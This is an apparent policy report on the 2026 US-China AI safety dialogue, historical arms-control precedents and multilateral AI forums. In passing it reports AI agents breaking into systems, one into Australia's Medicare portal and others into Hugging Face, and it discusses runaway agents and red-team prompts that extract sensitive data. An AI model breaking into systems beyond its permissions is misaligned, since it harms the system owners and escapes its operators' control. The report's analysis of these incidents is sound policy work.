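The governments agreed to the line within weeks, and a commitment to continue the dialogue partly resembles the working group. They did not announce the other three proposals. The proposal to publish research deserves more attention than it got, because the United States could benefit from it even if China published nothing in return. If Chinese developers used American control methods in their open models, everyone who encountered those models would be a little safer.

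Chinese scholars mostly want a limited agenda, though one broader than Bessent's in May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views aisafetychina summarizes, would concentrate on high-risk issues, ranging from cyberattacks and fraud to loss of control and nuclear command. She says that the exchange must be mutual, that China will not accept assessments the United States designs alone, and that neither country should use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific contacts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would go further and include jobs, climate change and public health. These are personal views, but they suggest that resistance in China is more to American-written rules than to new subjects.

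China Central Television made a similar demand in a late-August post that many observers read as a signal of Beijing's terms. The broadcaster wanted the two sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States to show that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress replies that American companies already face tighter limits than Chinese ones. In June the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, while its framework for frontier models exempts Chinese open-weight models. The reply seems fair, though a Chinese official could point out that the framework is voluntary and secret.

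### What the sceptics fear

American sceptics worry mainly that China will use the talks to buy time and learn secrets. Kimmel describes a vocal camp that thinks Beijing has little reason to concede anything in direct talks, because long negotiations delay changes it dislikes. Both governments may even be happy to talk and do nothing, since a dialogue makes them look responsible and gives them a result to announce at a summit.

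Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, judges summits by whether China carries out what it has already promised. He cites slow soybean purchases and a troubled Boeing order, and doubts that guardrails without enforcement or verification would constrain China. He is probably right about a promise to stop hacking, but his objection is weaker against an incident line, where a government gains little by lying and may avoid a crisis by telling the truth.

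Washington has not held back on chips during the talks, though one would expect it to if China were using them to delay American action. On November 16, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department, which Bessent runs, wrote that rule with the National Security Council. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, was therefore also restricting China's AI industry that week, and the dialogue survived. The administration did decline to act against Chinese open-weight models, but the Center for American Progress attributes that to objections from American technology companies.

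The fear of leaks is better founded. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. A detailed account of how testers broke a model's safeguards could also help others break them. Singer would therefore let the two sides discuss how to organize red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that extract sensitive data or any specialist biological knowledge that developers put into their models. He would also have American companies advise on what to hold back. These limits look workable, but they get harder to apply as talks get closer to what each side most wants to know about the other's best models.

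Opinion in the Senate doesn't follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks because he wanted some kind of international agreement. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Therefore, the Democrats' victory in both chambers in the November midterms doesn't obviously help or hurt the dialogue.

### What thirteen experts thought was possible

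To find out which subjects could withstand the tension between the United States and China, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six were people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress on it, and for value, meaning its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

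Four topics came out on top when Kimmel combined the two scores:

- AI models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the Track 2 experts were more optimistic about what was possible on nearly every topic. The former officials gave cooperation a better than even chance on only two topics: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Non-state actors, supposed to be the easy subject, did not get those odds.

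This survey covers only 13 of one man's contacts, and others might have answered differently. The Track 2 participants have some stake in believing that dialogue works, while the former officials may be too discouraged by talks that failed for reasons unrelated to AI. The officials' two choices are still interesting. Fixing open-source software helps everyone who uses it and requires no restraint. Nuclear risk concerns the governments' own weapons, which ought to make it much harder to discuss than terrorism, yet it was the subject of the first AI understanding that both governments put in writing.

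The difficulty of an agreement may depend less on who the wrongdoer is than on how much each country must give up. Neither the United States nor China planned to let a computer launch nuclear weapons, so promising not to required little of them. A serious effort to stop terrorists from using open-weight models would demand much more of China, even though terrorists are a shared enemy. Negotiators who start with non-state actors and then move on to states may therefore be ordering their subjects by the wrong measure.

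### The record from May to November 2026

| Kind of widening | May 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Non-state actors, in Bessent's account; China gave no scope | Also runaway agents, testing before release, and military decisions |
| Participants | Two governments | Two governments |
| Obligations | A promise to hold talks | Also a promise to set up an incident channel, and an unwritten understanding on military decisions |
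| Checking | None | None |

The agenda grew. In September it also included open- and closed-weight models, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. Bessent expected it to grow further. In his November 10 speech, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he said that as AI advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". Some of this growth may be the American side catching up with China, whose ambassador had hinted at a wider agenda before the May summit.

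The July incidents, along with two presidents who wanted something to announce, explain this much better than the step-by-step theory does. The dialogue did not meet between May and September 20, and Bessent was talking about uncontrollable agents the next day, so working-level trust had no time to form. Chan offers another explanation, that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more relaxed about allowing the talks. If so, the agenda could shrink again when a Chinese model takes the lead.

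No third country has joined the AI dialogue. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, however, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration promising dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The article calls three-way nuclear negotiations neither fair nor realistic for now, because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. China, which is building more warheads, might make a similar argument about AI computing power.

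The two governments also have not announced a formal role for companies or outside scientists. As an easy first step, Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments on the dialogue, as it did in June for the new US–China Board of Trade.

The two governments made slight progress on obligations. The incident channel is a real promise, firmer than the unwritten military understanding. Trump said after Shenzhen that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint, but he had rejected global AI rules in a speech there the same week. Chan told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

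The two governments made no progress on verification. Even a working incident channel would carry only what each government chose to share, and neither has offered the other a way to check it.

### Where the shared enemy runs out

This approach has worked least well on hostile use by states, distillation and the speed of development. On each of these subjects, at least one government would have to give up something that it values and that its rival would like it to lose.

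When states themselves make hostile use of AI, both governments are attackers as well as victims. Each would like the other to stop spying, but it alone gains from its own spying, while both would benefit from a truce. Their military understanding was probably possible because it did not affect competition between them. Defending it on CNBC, Bessent said that keeping humans involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times. Generals on both sides would expect to order a major operation themselves anyway. A rule that stopped either military from fielding drones that choose their own targets would strongly affect competition, and Bessent did not describe one.

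Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can copy much of its ability cheaply. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reports that American companies suspect Chinese firms of using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers. One country's loss is the other's gain, and there is no third party to blame. Washington calls distillation theft while Beijing calls it competition, and Bessent has linked it to possible sanctions. China could agree to stop distillation in return for easier access to chips, but Singer, as well as MacCarthy and Schonander, opposes offering chips for safety concessions, and Bessent wants to keep the lead that the chip controls protect. The conflict may ease if Chinese models overtake American ones, since Chinese companies would then have models worth copying.

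The speed of development may be the hardest subject, because any agreement on it has to settle who stays ahead. Suppose the United States leads by eight months, and both sides agree that nobody may build a model more powerful than today's best. Chinese companies would keep working until they reached that limit, and the lead would be gone in less than a year. If both countries instead stopped all work on new models, the American lead would last as long as the pause. Each government could probably accept only the agreement that favored it.

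American officials have also given reasons not to want either version. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on September 8. The Center for American Progress reads this two ways. If he meant that the United States would pause if China did, the problem is one of reassurance, and talks could help. If he would refuse regardless, it is what Oye called Deadlock. His later remarks fit the second reading better. In November he said that American labs should keep a substantial lead because "they are our shield against SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Trump similarly said, "Whoever wins SI wins".

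China may be no more willing to discuss harder subjects. Kimmel doubts proposals such as *Plan A*, a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing could see such a deal as a covert way to contain it, and notes that China appears to be building toward nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind.

A conditional agreement might be easier to reach than a pause. The two governments could decide now what test result or accident would be bad enough for both to slow down, which is roughly the second of the think tank's five proposals. Neither would give up anything on the day of signing, and the common threat would be an AI system that nobody controls. But the country with the most advanced models would probably reach the threshold first. For now that is the United States, so Washington would be agreeing to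 a limit that is likely to slow its own companies before China's.

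## Has an agreement between rivals grown into one among many before?

No third country has joined the American and Chinese talks on AI. Private understandings between two rivals have led to wide agreements before, usually when negotiations among many countries had stalled and the rivals settled something between themselves that allowed the negotiations to continue. Rivals have seldom finished a deal that others then signed.

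### Nuclear weapons: identical drafts with a blank article

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five nuclear powers and commits every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons. Ireland pressed the United Nations for such a treaty in 1959, years before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one. Both superpowers wanted few countries to have nuclear weapons. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) suggest that Moscow most feared a West German bomb, while Washington also worried about Israel, India and China.

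The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in an eighteen-country committee that they chaired together and had set up by agreement with each other in 1961, according to a State Department history. Drafting had to wait until Washington gave up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force that might have given West Germany too large a role. On August 24, 1967, the two countries presented identical drafts with Article III, on inspections, left blank. Western European countries thought that Euratom, their joint atomic agency, already inspected them well enough, but the Soviets suspected them of trying to escape the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In December a Soviet diplomat told the Americans that the non-nuclear countries were ganging up on both of them and that they had a month or two left to agree. In January Moscow accepted an American compromise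 that required countries to accept IAEA safeguards but let them negotiate those safeguards as a group.

Other countries also changed the draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mexico proposed an article obliging the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, which became Article VI. The United States wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany secured a limit of 25 years, with an option to extend. Members also got access to civilian nuclear technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that allies of either superpower had a further reason to join, because they could do without their own bombs if they trusted their protector.

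The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Some countries stayed out because others did. Pakistan would not sign unless India signed, and Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil had not signed. France and China, both nuclear powers by 1968, joined only in 1992.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 members. In the mid-1960s American intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build a bomb. Only five more countries have built one since, and one of them, South Africa, gave its weapons up. How much of this the treaty caused is disputed. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers had to collude to coerce some countries, and could do so only because most complied willingly. Political scientist Etel Solingen gives more weight to what leaders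 needed to survive politically at home. American pressure did matter in South Korea and Taiwan, which both voted for the treaty, later worked toward a bomb, and then stopped.

In 1968 a State Department analyst saw that the main loophole in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would let a country legally assemble nearly everything it needed for nuclear weapons, then withdraw and build them. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members still have legal obligations under the treaty, although in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final text at their five-yearly review, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

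### Chemical weapons: a rehearsal before the treaty

By 1990 the United States had 31,500 US tons of chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization*, and the Soviet Union had even more. A ban had been on the agenda of negotiators in Geneva since 1968, but the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline* shows that the two powers held it up for years. In 1984 Moscow dismissed an American draft treaty that called for systematic on-site inspections, but in 1987 it accepted inspections that no country could refuse.

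In September 1989, in Wyoming, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to practice checking each other's chemical weapons. Each would tell the other how much it had, which chemicals, and where it made and stored them, though it could keep the locations of a few storage sites secret at first. Each would also let the other visit some of those sites and two ordinary chemical factories. In 1994, after a more detailed exchange of data, the United States and Russia each carried out five inspections in the other's country. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American inspectors gained experience that they could later use, to some extent, under the worldwide Chemical Weapons Convention.

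In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a firmer accord, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990). The two countries promised to stop production, cut their stocks to 5,000 metric tons each by the end of 2002, and allow inspectors to stay permanently at the destruction sites. Within eight years of a worldwide convention taking effect, each would cut its stocks to 500 tons. A special conference would then decide whether enough countries had joined for everyone to destroy the rest. A side statement gave what amounted to a veto to countries that had declared their stocks early and joined promptly.

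Countries without chemical weapons must have seen this as permission for the superpowers to keep some. In May 1991 Bush dropped the condition and committed the United States to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the convention taking effect. He offered technical help to other countries that did the same. He also proposed that members refuse to sell weapons-related materials to countries that stayed out, the sort of penalty needed in Barrett's models. The convention includes a version of this penalty.

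Australia and the German chairman of the talks wrote the compromises that finished the text, and 130 countries signed it in January 1993. It took effect in April 1997. The bilateral accord never entered into force. It was valuable because it set an example and got the two largest owners to agree on what inspectors could see.

Wyoming Public Media's *The world is officially 'free' of chemical weapons. Here's what that means* (2023) reported that in July 2023 the United States became the last of eight countries to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons. Countries may not declare every weapon they have. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons.

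### Biological weapons: matching drafts, no inspectors

Like the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention began with matching drafts, which the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1971. It opened for signature eight months later. The negotiators were quick because they left out the hardest part, an inspectorate to check that countries obeyed the ban. Countries could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

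The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons program in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but could prove little until defectors talked and Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992. Members then spent years drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose American companies' secrets and still miss cheats, and members have not agreed on an inspection system since.

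The Biological Weapons Convention has some value, since almost every country belongs to it and no government now defends having biological weapons. But it has been badly broken, while the ban on chemical weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union also helped to produce, has been effective. The most obvious difference is that the chemical weapons ban has inspections.

### Terrorists: a binding order and an open club

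The cases closest to today's AI talks are about keeping weapons from non-state actors. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every country to outlaw the making, possession and trafficking of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and to control the materials at home and at the border. The United States and the United Kingdom discussed the first drafts, then brought in the other three permanent members of the Council, including Russia, which had a draft of its own. The elected members saw the text only after those five had agreed.

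The process took several months. More than 30 countries outside the Council commented at an open meeting six days before the vote. India objected that fifteen countries were legislating for everybody, and Pakistan feared that the resolution could justify the use of force, which the British and Americans denied. Pakistan also said that it would not automatically accept control lists written by small groups of supplier countries. Other countries got little in return, mainly an invitation to ask for help with writing and enforcing their laws. A committee reads the reports governments send in, but it has no inspectors.

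The resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, point out that this covers an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without permission. An AI agreement with that definition would cover a company that broke its government's rules on dangerous models, but it would do little about agents that escaped from a company following the rules.

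Two years later Presidents Bush and Putin started a looser arrangement. NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* lists its eight principles, which cover matters such as guarding nuclear materials, detecting smuggling and sharing information. Thirteen governments, including China's, adopted them in October 2006. Any other country could join by sending a letter of support to the American and Russian co-chairs, if they approved. By June 2008 there were 76 members. Pakistan and Israel joined in 2007, according to the State Department's *The Global Initiative To Combat Nuclear Terrorism*, and India joined too, though none of the three has ever signed the NPT.

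Members ran exercises, such as one in which police practiced treating the site of a radioactive bomb as a crime scene. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on the Contributions of the Global Initiative*, the co-chairs counted nearly 80 such activities by 2016. Nobody checked whether members kept the principles, and nobody has shown that the exercises prevented an attack, though that would be hard to show. The initiative had about 90 members by 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, but it could not run without its two founders and suspended all official meetings that year.

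### Climate: letting each country choose its own number

The 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen ended badly, largely because rich countries wanted China and other developing countries to accept limits on emissions, while the developing countries thought the rich should go first. On November 12, 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced emissions targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising around 2030.

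Neither leader had persuaded the other to accept a painful target. They agreed that rich and developing countries would all state targets, and that each would choose its own. They also agreed on a sentence saying that each country's responsibilities vary with its "national circumstances", and that wording reappeared in the Paris Agreement of December 2015. By the time the Paris conference opened, more than 180 countries had put forward their own targets. Rich countries also renewed their pledge of $100 billion a year to poorer countries, a promise they first met in 2022, two years late.

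Under the Paris Agreement, countries report their progress and experts review the reports, but countries face no penalty for missing a target. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026, and the agreement has continued without it. The agreement has probably lowered expected warming somewhat, but existing pledges still fall well short of holding warming below 2°C. That shortfall is roughly what the theory of self-enforcing treaties would predict for an agreement that almost every country could join with little sacrifice.

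### Two deals that never widened

American and Soviet leaders started limiting their long-range nuclear weapons with SALT I in 1972. New START was the last treaty in that series, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. The treaty, which expired on February 5, 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did not limit warheads in storage. The two sides checked each other through on-site inspections, exchanges of data, a ban on interfering with satellites, and a joint commission for disputes, according to Bunn's *Last nuclear weapons limits expired*. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

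The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow were the best-verified agreements of all, but no third country ever joined the limits. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* explains that this hardly mattered for decades because the other arsenals were too small to upset the balance. China's growing arsenal has changed that. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, says that real arms control is now impossible without China. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied in February that Chinese and US forces "are not on the same level at all", according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

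An arms limit designed for two equal powers does not work for a third country with fewer weapons. A lower limit would require China to accept permanent inferiority, while the same limit would encourage it to build more weapons.

The declaration that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents issued in Shenzhen on November 19 contains no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi's own statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may be a small opening. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, saw no grounds to speak of renewed arms control talks, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

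Other countries adopted the 2015 promise between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets for their companies, but this mostly didn't lead to wider restraint. Britain got a similar promise from China the following month, and in November the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, endorsed the same rule for all its members.

Some evidence suggests that China kept the promise for a while. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups it suspected of being based in China had dropped steeply. But by its count the drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. American charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014, Xi's shake-up of the military and the threat of sanctions are plausible causes. In late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was violating the deal, though with far fewer attacks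 than before it. By then the Justice Department had also charged two hackers with stealing from dozens of companies for China's intelligence service. The deal probably reduced the theft, or at least made it less visible, for two or three years, but the two governments had no agreed way to determine whether it had been broken.

### What the agreements that spread had in common

| Agreement | What the rivals settled first | What others got | How members check | Did it spread? |
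|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Identical drafts, then inspections | Civilian nuclear technology, a promise on disarmament | IAEA inspectors | 191 members |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Matching drafts | A ban that applied to the powerful too | Complaints only | Almost every country |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Data exchange, trial inspections, deep cuts | The same, plus trade and technical help | International inspectors | Almost every country |
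| Resolution 1540, 2004 | A draft among the five permanent members | Offers of help | Reports to a committee | Binding on all UN members |
| Nuclear terrorism initiative, 2006 | A statement of principles | Training and contacts | None | About 90 members, then suspended |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | The form of targets | Freedom to choose a target, money | Reports and expert review | Almost every country |
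| Strategic arms limits, 1972–2026 | Equal ceilings | Nothing direct | Inspections, satellites | No |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | A promise about intent | The same promise | None | In words |

In most of the agreements that spread to other countries, the two powers gave up little that they wanted to keep. The NPT let them keep their bombs, Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of America's aging chemical weapons in 1985, and Obama and Xi picked their own climate targets. But limits on strategic arms would have required China to stop building them, and limits on hacking would have required it to give up something profitable. Similarly, the easiest promises in the AI talks have been those that changed nobody's plans.

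Other countries also had some power over the text, or got something in return for accepting it. The Soviet diplomat's remark about ganging up suggests that pressure from the have-nots helped push the superpowers into agreeing at all, so these concessions were not generosity.

Having an institution that no single country controlled also made a difference. The IAEA kept inspecting through the crises between Washington and Moscow, and the Paris Agreement has survived American withdrawal because a UN secretariat runs it. The nuclear terrorism initiative had many members, but its founders continued to chair it.

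Eight famous cases can't prove any of this, because histories rarely cover treaties that rivals tried to widen and then abandoned. Several of the successes were also partly due to luck. The end of the Cold War alone explains much of the timing of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The system that keeps nuclear weapons from terrorists rests on controls over materials, each government's duty to police its own territory, and a consensus that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng Lefeng describes these three supports in the Brookings essays and warns against applying them to AI unchanged. The last two could carry over fairly well, but the controls over materials are a problem. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to make, and an inspector can notice if some is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original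 in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Few companies can make them, and a country needs a great many to train a frontier model. An agreement modeled on the NPT might therefore help limit who builds the next generation of models. It could do little about models that are already published, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and offices and universities everywhere already have those chips.

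Private ownership does not necessarily prevent inspections. Chemical factories were also private, and many handled ingredients with both peaceful and military uses. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private American plant to find a procedure that would reassure other countries without disrupting the business much, and the Soviet Union and others then held trials at home. But chemical companies earned nothing from nerve gas and lost little by letting inspectors look for it. AI companies have more to lose, because their most dangerous model is usually also their best product. The United States' 2001 objection to inspections of biotechnology firms is therefore a better guide to what AI companies will say than the chemical trials are.

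The speed of copying is a harder problem. The NPT took nine years from Ireland's proposal to signing, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took 29 from the issue's arrival on the agenda to entry into force. China's best open-weight models are perhaps eight months behind the frontier, so a list of forbidden models that took nine years to negotiate would be long out of date when it was signed. An AI agreement would have to fix a procedure for updating its limits rather than the limits themselves. The chemical convention's lists can be amended, and countries set new targets every five years under the Paris Agreement, but either process would have to be far faster to work for AI.

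Washington and Beijing also have less influence over other countries than Washington and Moscow had in 1968, when each superpower had a bloc of allies that depended on it for protection. China's only formal defense treaty is with North Korea. Washington and Beijing could still offer or withhold access to chips, models and testing expertise, but India and France might prefer to develop their own, as both did with nuclear weapons.

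One small attempt to extend a bilateral agreement to more countries has already failed. The first draft of the final text for the May 2026 NPT review mentioned keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima. The fourth draft dropped it, along with much of the stronger language on disarmament. The conference president was cutting whatever stood in the way of consensus, so this may be weak evidence of opposition to the principle itself. Still, it was cut even though two of the five recognized nuclear powers had already put it in writing.

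### What carries over

Rehearsing the checks first is probably the most useful habit to copy. American and Chinese experts could run the same tests on models that both countries have already made public, where there is little to steal, and see whether their results match before anyone makes promises that depend on those tests. The rehearsal would be useful even if the bilateral deal collapsed, as the chemical one did, or no treaty followed.

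For misuse by non-state actors, Resolution 1540 offers a model that doesn't depend on scarce materials. Governments could oblige each other to outlaw certain uses of AI and to police the companies on their territory. The resolution also took months, while treaties take decades. But somebody has to write the list of what is dangerous, as Pakistan pointed out, and a list drawn up by two AI powers would meet the same resistance. All five permanent members would also have to agree, and those with their own AI companies would want exemptions.

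Agreements to warn of incidents can spread one pair of countries at a time. The United States and Russia tell each other before they launch certain missiles, and so do China and Russia, under separate agreements. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a three-way agreement, and points out that China has voluntarily given the United States notice of two missile tests into the Pacific since 2024. It also suggests that China set up an equivalent of the centers in Washington and Moscow that handle such messages around the clock. On September 11, 2001, the United States used its center to assure the Kremlin that the American alert was not aimed at Russia. Australia could sign a similar agreement on AI incidents with the United States now, without waiting for China.

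## What can the wider forums do that two powers cannot?

The official talks between Washington and Beijing leave out Australia, where an American company's AI agent broke into the Medicare portal, and Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where scam compounds operate. These countries can turn to a UN dialogue, a series of summits, a network of testing institutes, a European treaty, a new organization in Shanghai and, since November 21, 2026, talks on rules for autonomous weapons. Almost nothing these forums have produced is binding, but they reach places and people that the two powers would probably overlook.

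### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

In August 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it with companies, academics and campaigners at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI. The arrangement loosely resembles the one for climate change, in which a scientific panel informs negotiations between governments, but the Dialogue does not include negotiations.

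The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve as individuals, according to IT-Online, a South African news site that carried the UN's announcement of the Dialogue. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

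The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, ten months after the resolution, which is quick for the UN. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also warned that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. An annual report has the same problem when new models appear every few months. The panel also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, and these may be more useful.

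The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. The EU's diplomatic service gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 people in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). By either count, most countries took part. The main result was a summary by the two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who reported calls for more computing power, skills and knowledge-sharing, and for protecting human rights and children. The summary does not commit governments to any action. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

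### The summits and the testing institutes

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration, which warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, including OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

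After Seoul, the summits became larger and focused less on danger. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries endorsed a declaration mostly about spreading AI's benefits. The United States and China both endorsed it, but it contained only voluntary initiatives. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

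The growth from 28 countries to 86 fits Barrett's theory about undemanding agreements. The Seoul promises were the strongest result of the series because frontier developers made them. But no outsider had the job of checking them, and OpenAI's promise did not stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

The summits also helped start national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Britain and the United States opened the first. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network to compare methods and work toward common standards. China is not a member. *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন* (Prothom Alo, 2026), by a former official who oversaw UNESCO's work on AI ethics, argues that under Trump the American institute has shifted its emphasis from safety to national security and strategic competition. The institute, now called CAISI, has published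 tests of Chinese models that fit that description. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, though the new name doesn't change how to test whether a model helps someone make a toxin.

Membership beyond the great powers has already been useful. In 2025 the institutes published a joint test of models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, which found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. Kiswahili was an obvious choice because Kenya is a member, but American and Chinese testers working alone would probably not have thought to check it.

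### A treaty with one ratification, and rules for weapons

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must make sure public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's principles directly or take other appropriate measures. Norway has promised to apply the principles directly, Ukraine has chosen to take other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act.

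By October 2026, twenty countries and the EU had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Uruguay, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so it does not yet bind anyone. It also excludes national defense and lets governments exempt national security work. It could help someone wronged by a biased benefits system in another member country, but it offers little protection against a runaway agent or a pathogen.

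EU law has more force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models, including American and Chinese firms that sell in Europe, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. This gives 27 countries joint leverage over frontier developers. Few other groups of countries could do the same, because EU members have spent decades transferring powers to common institutions and no large AI company wants to lose the European market.

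Autonomous weapons are the one military subject that many countries are about to negotiate. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block the result.

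The experts in Geneva will have to settle in writing the points that Trump and Xi left vague in their unwritten understanding on military AI. The two presidents also cannot speak for Turkey, Israel and Ukraine, which build or use large numbers of drones and take part in the Geneva process.

### China's organization in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists them all, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Pakistan. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 31, according to Fudan University (2026). By August 12, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was putting the number of founders at 38.

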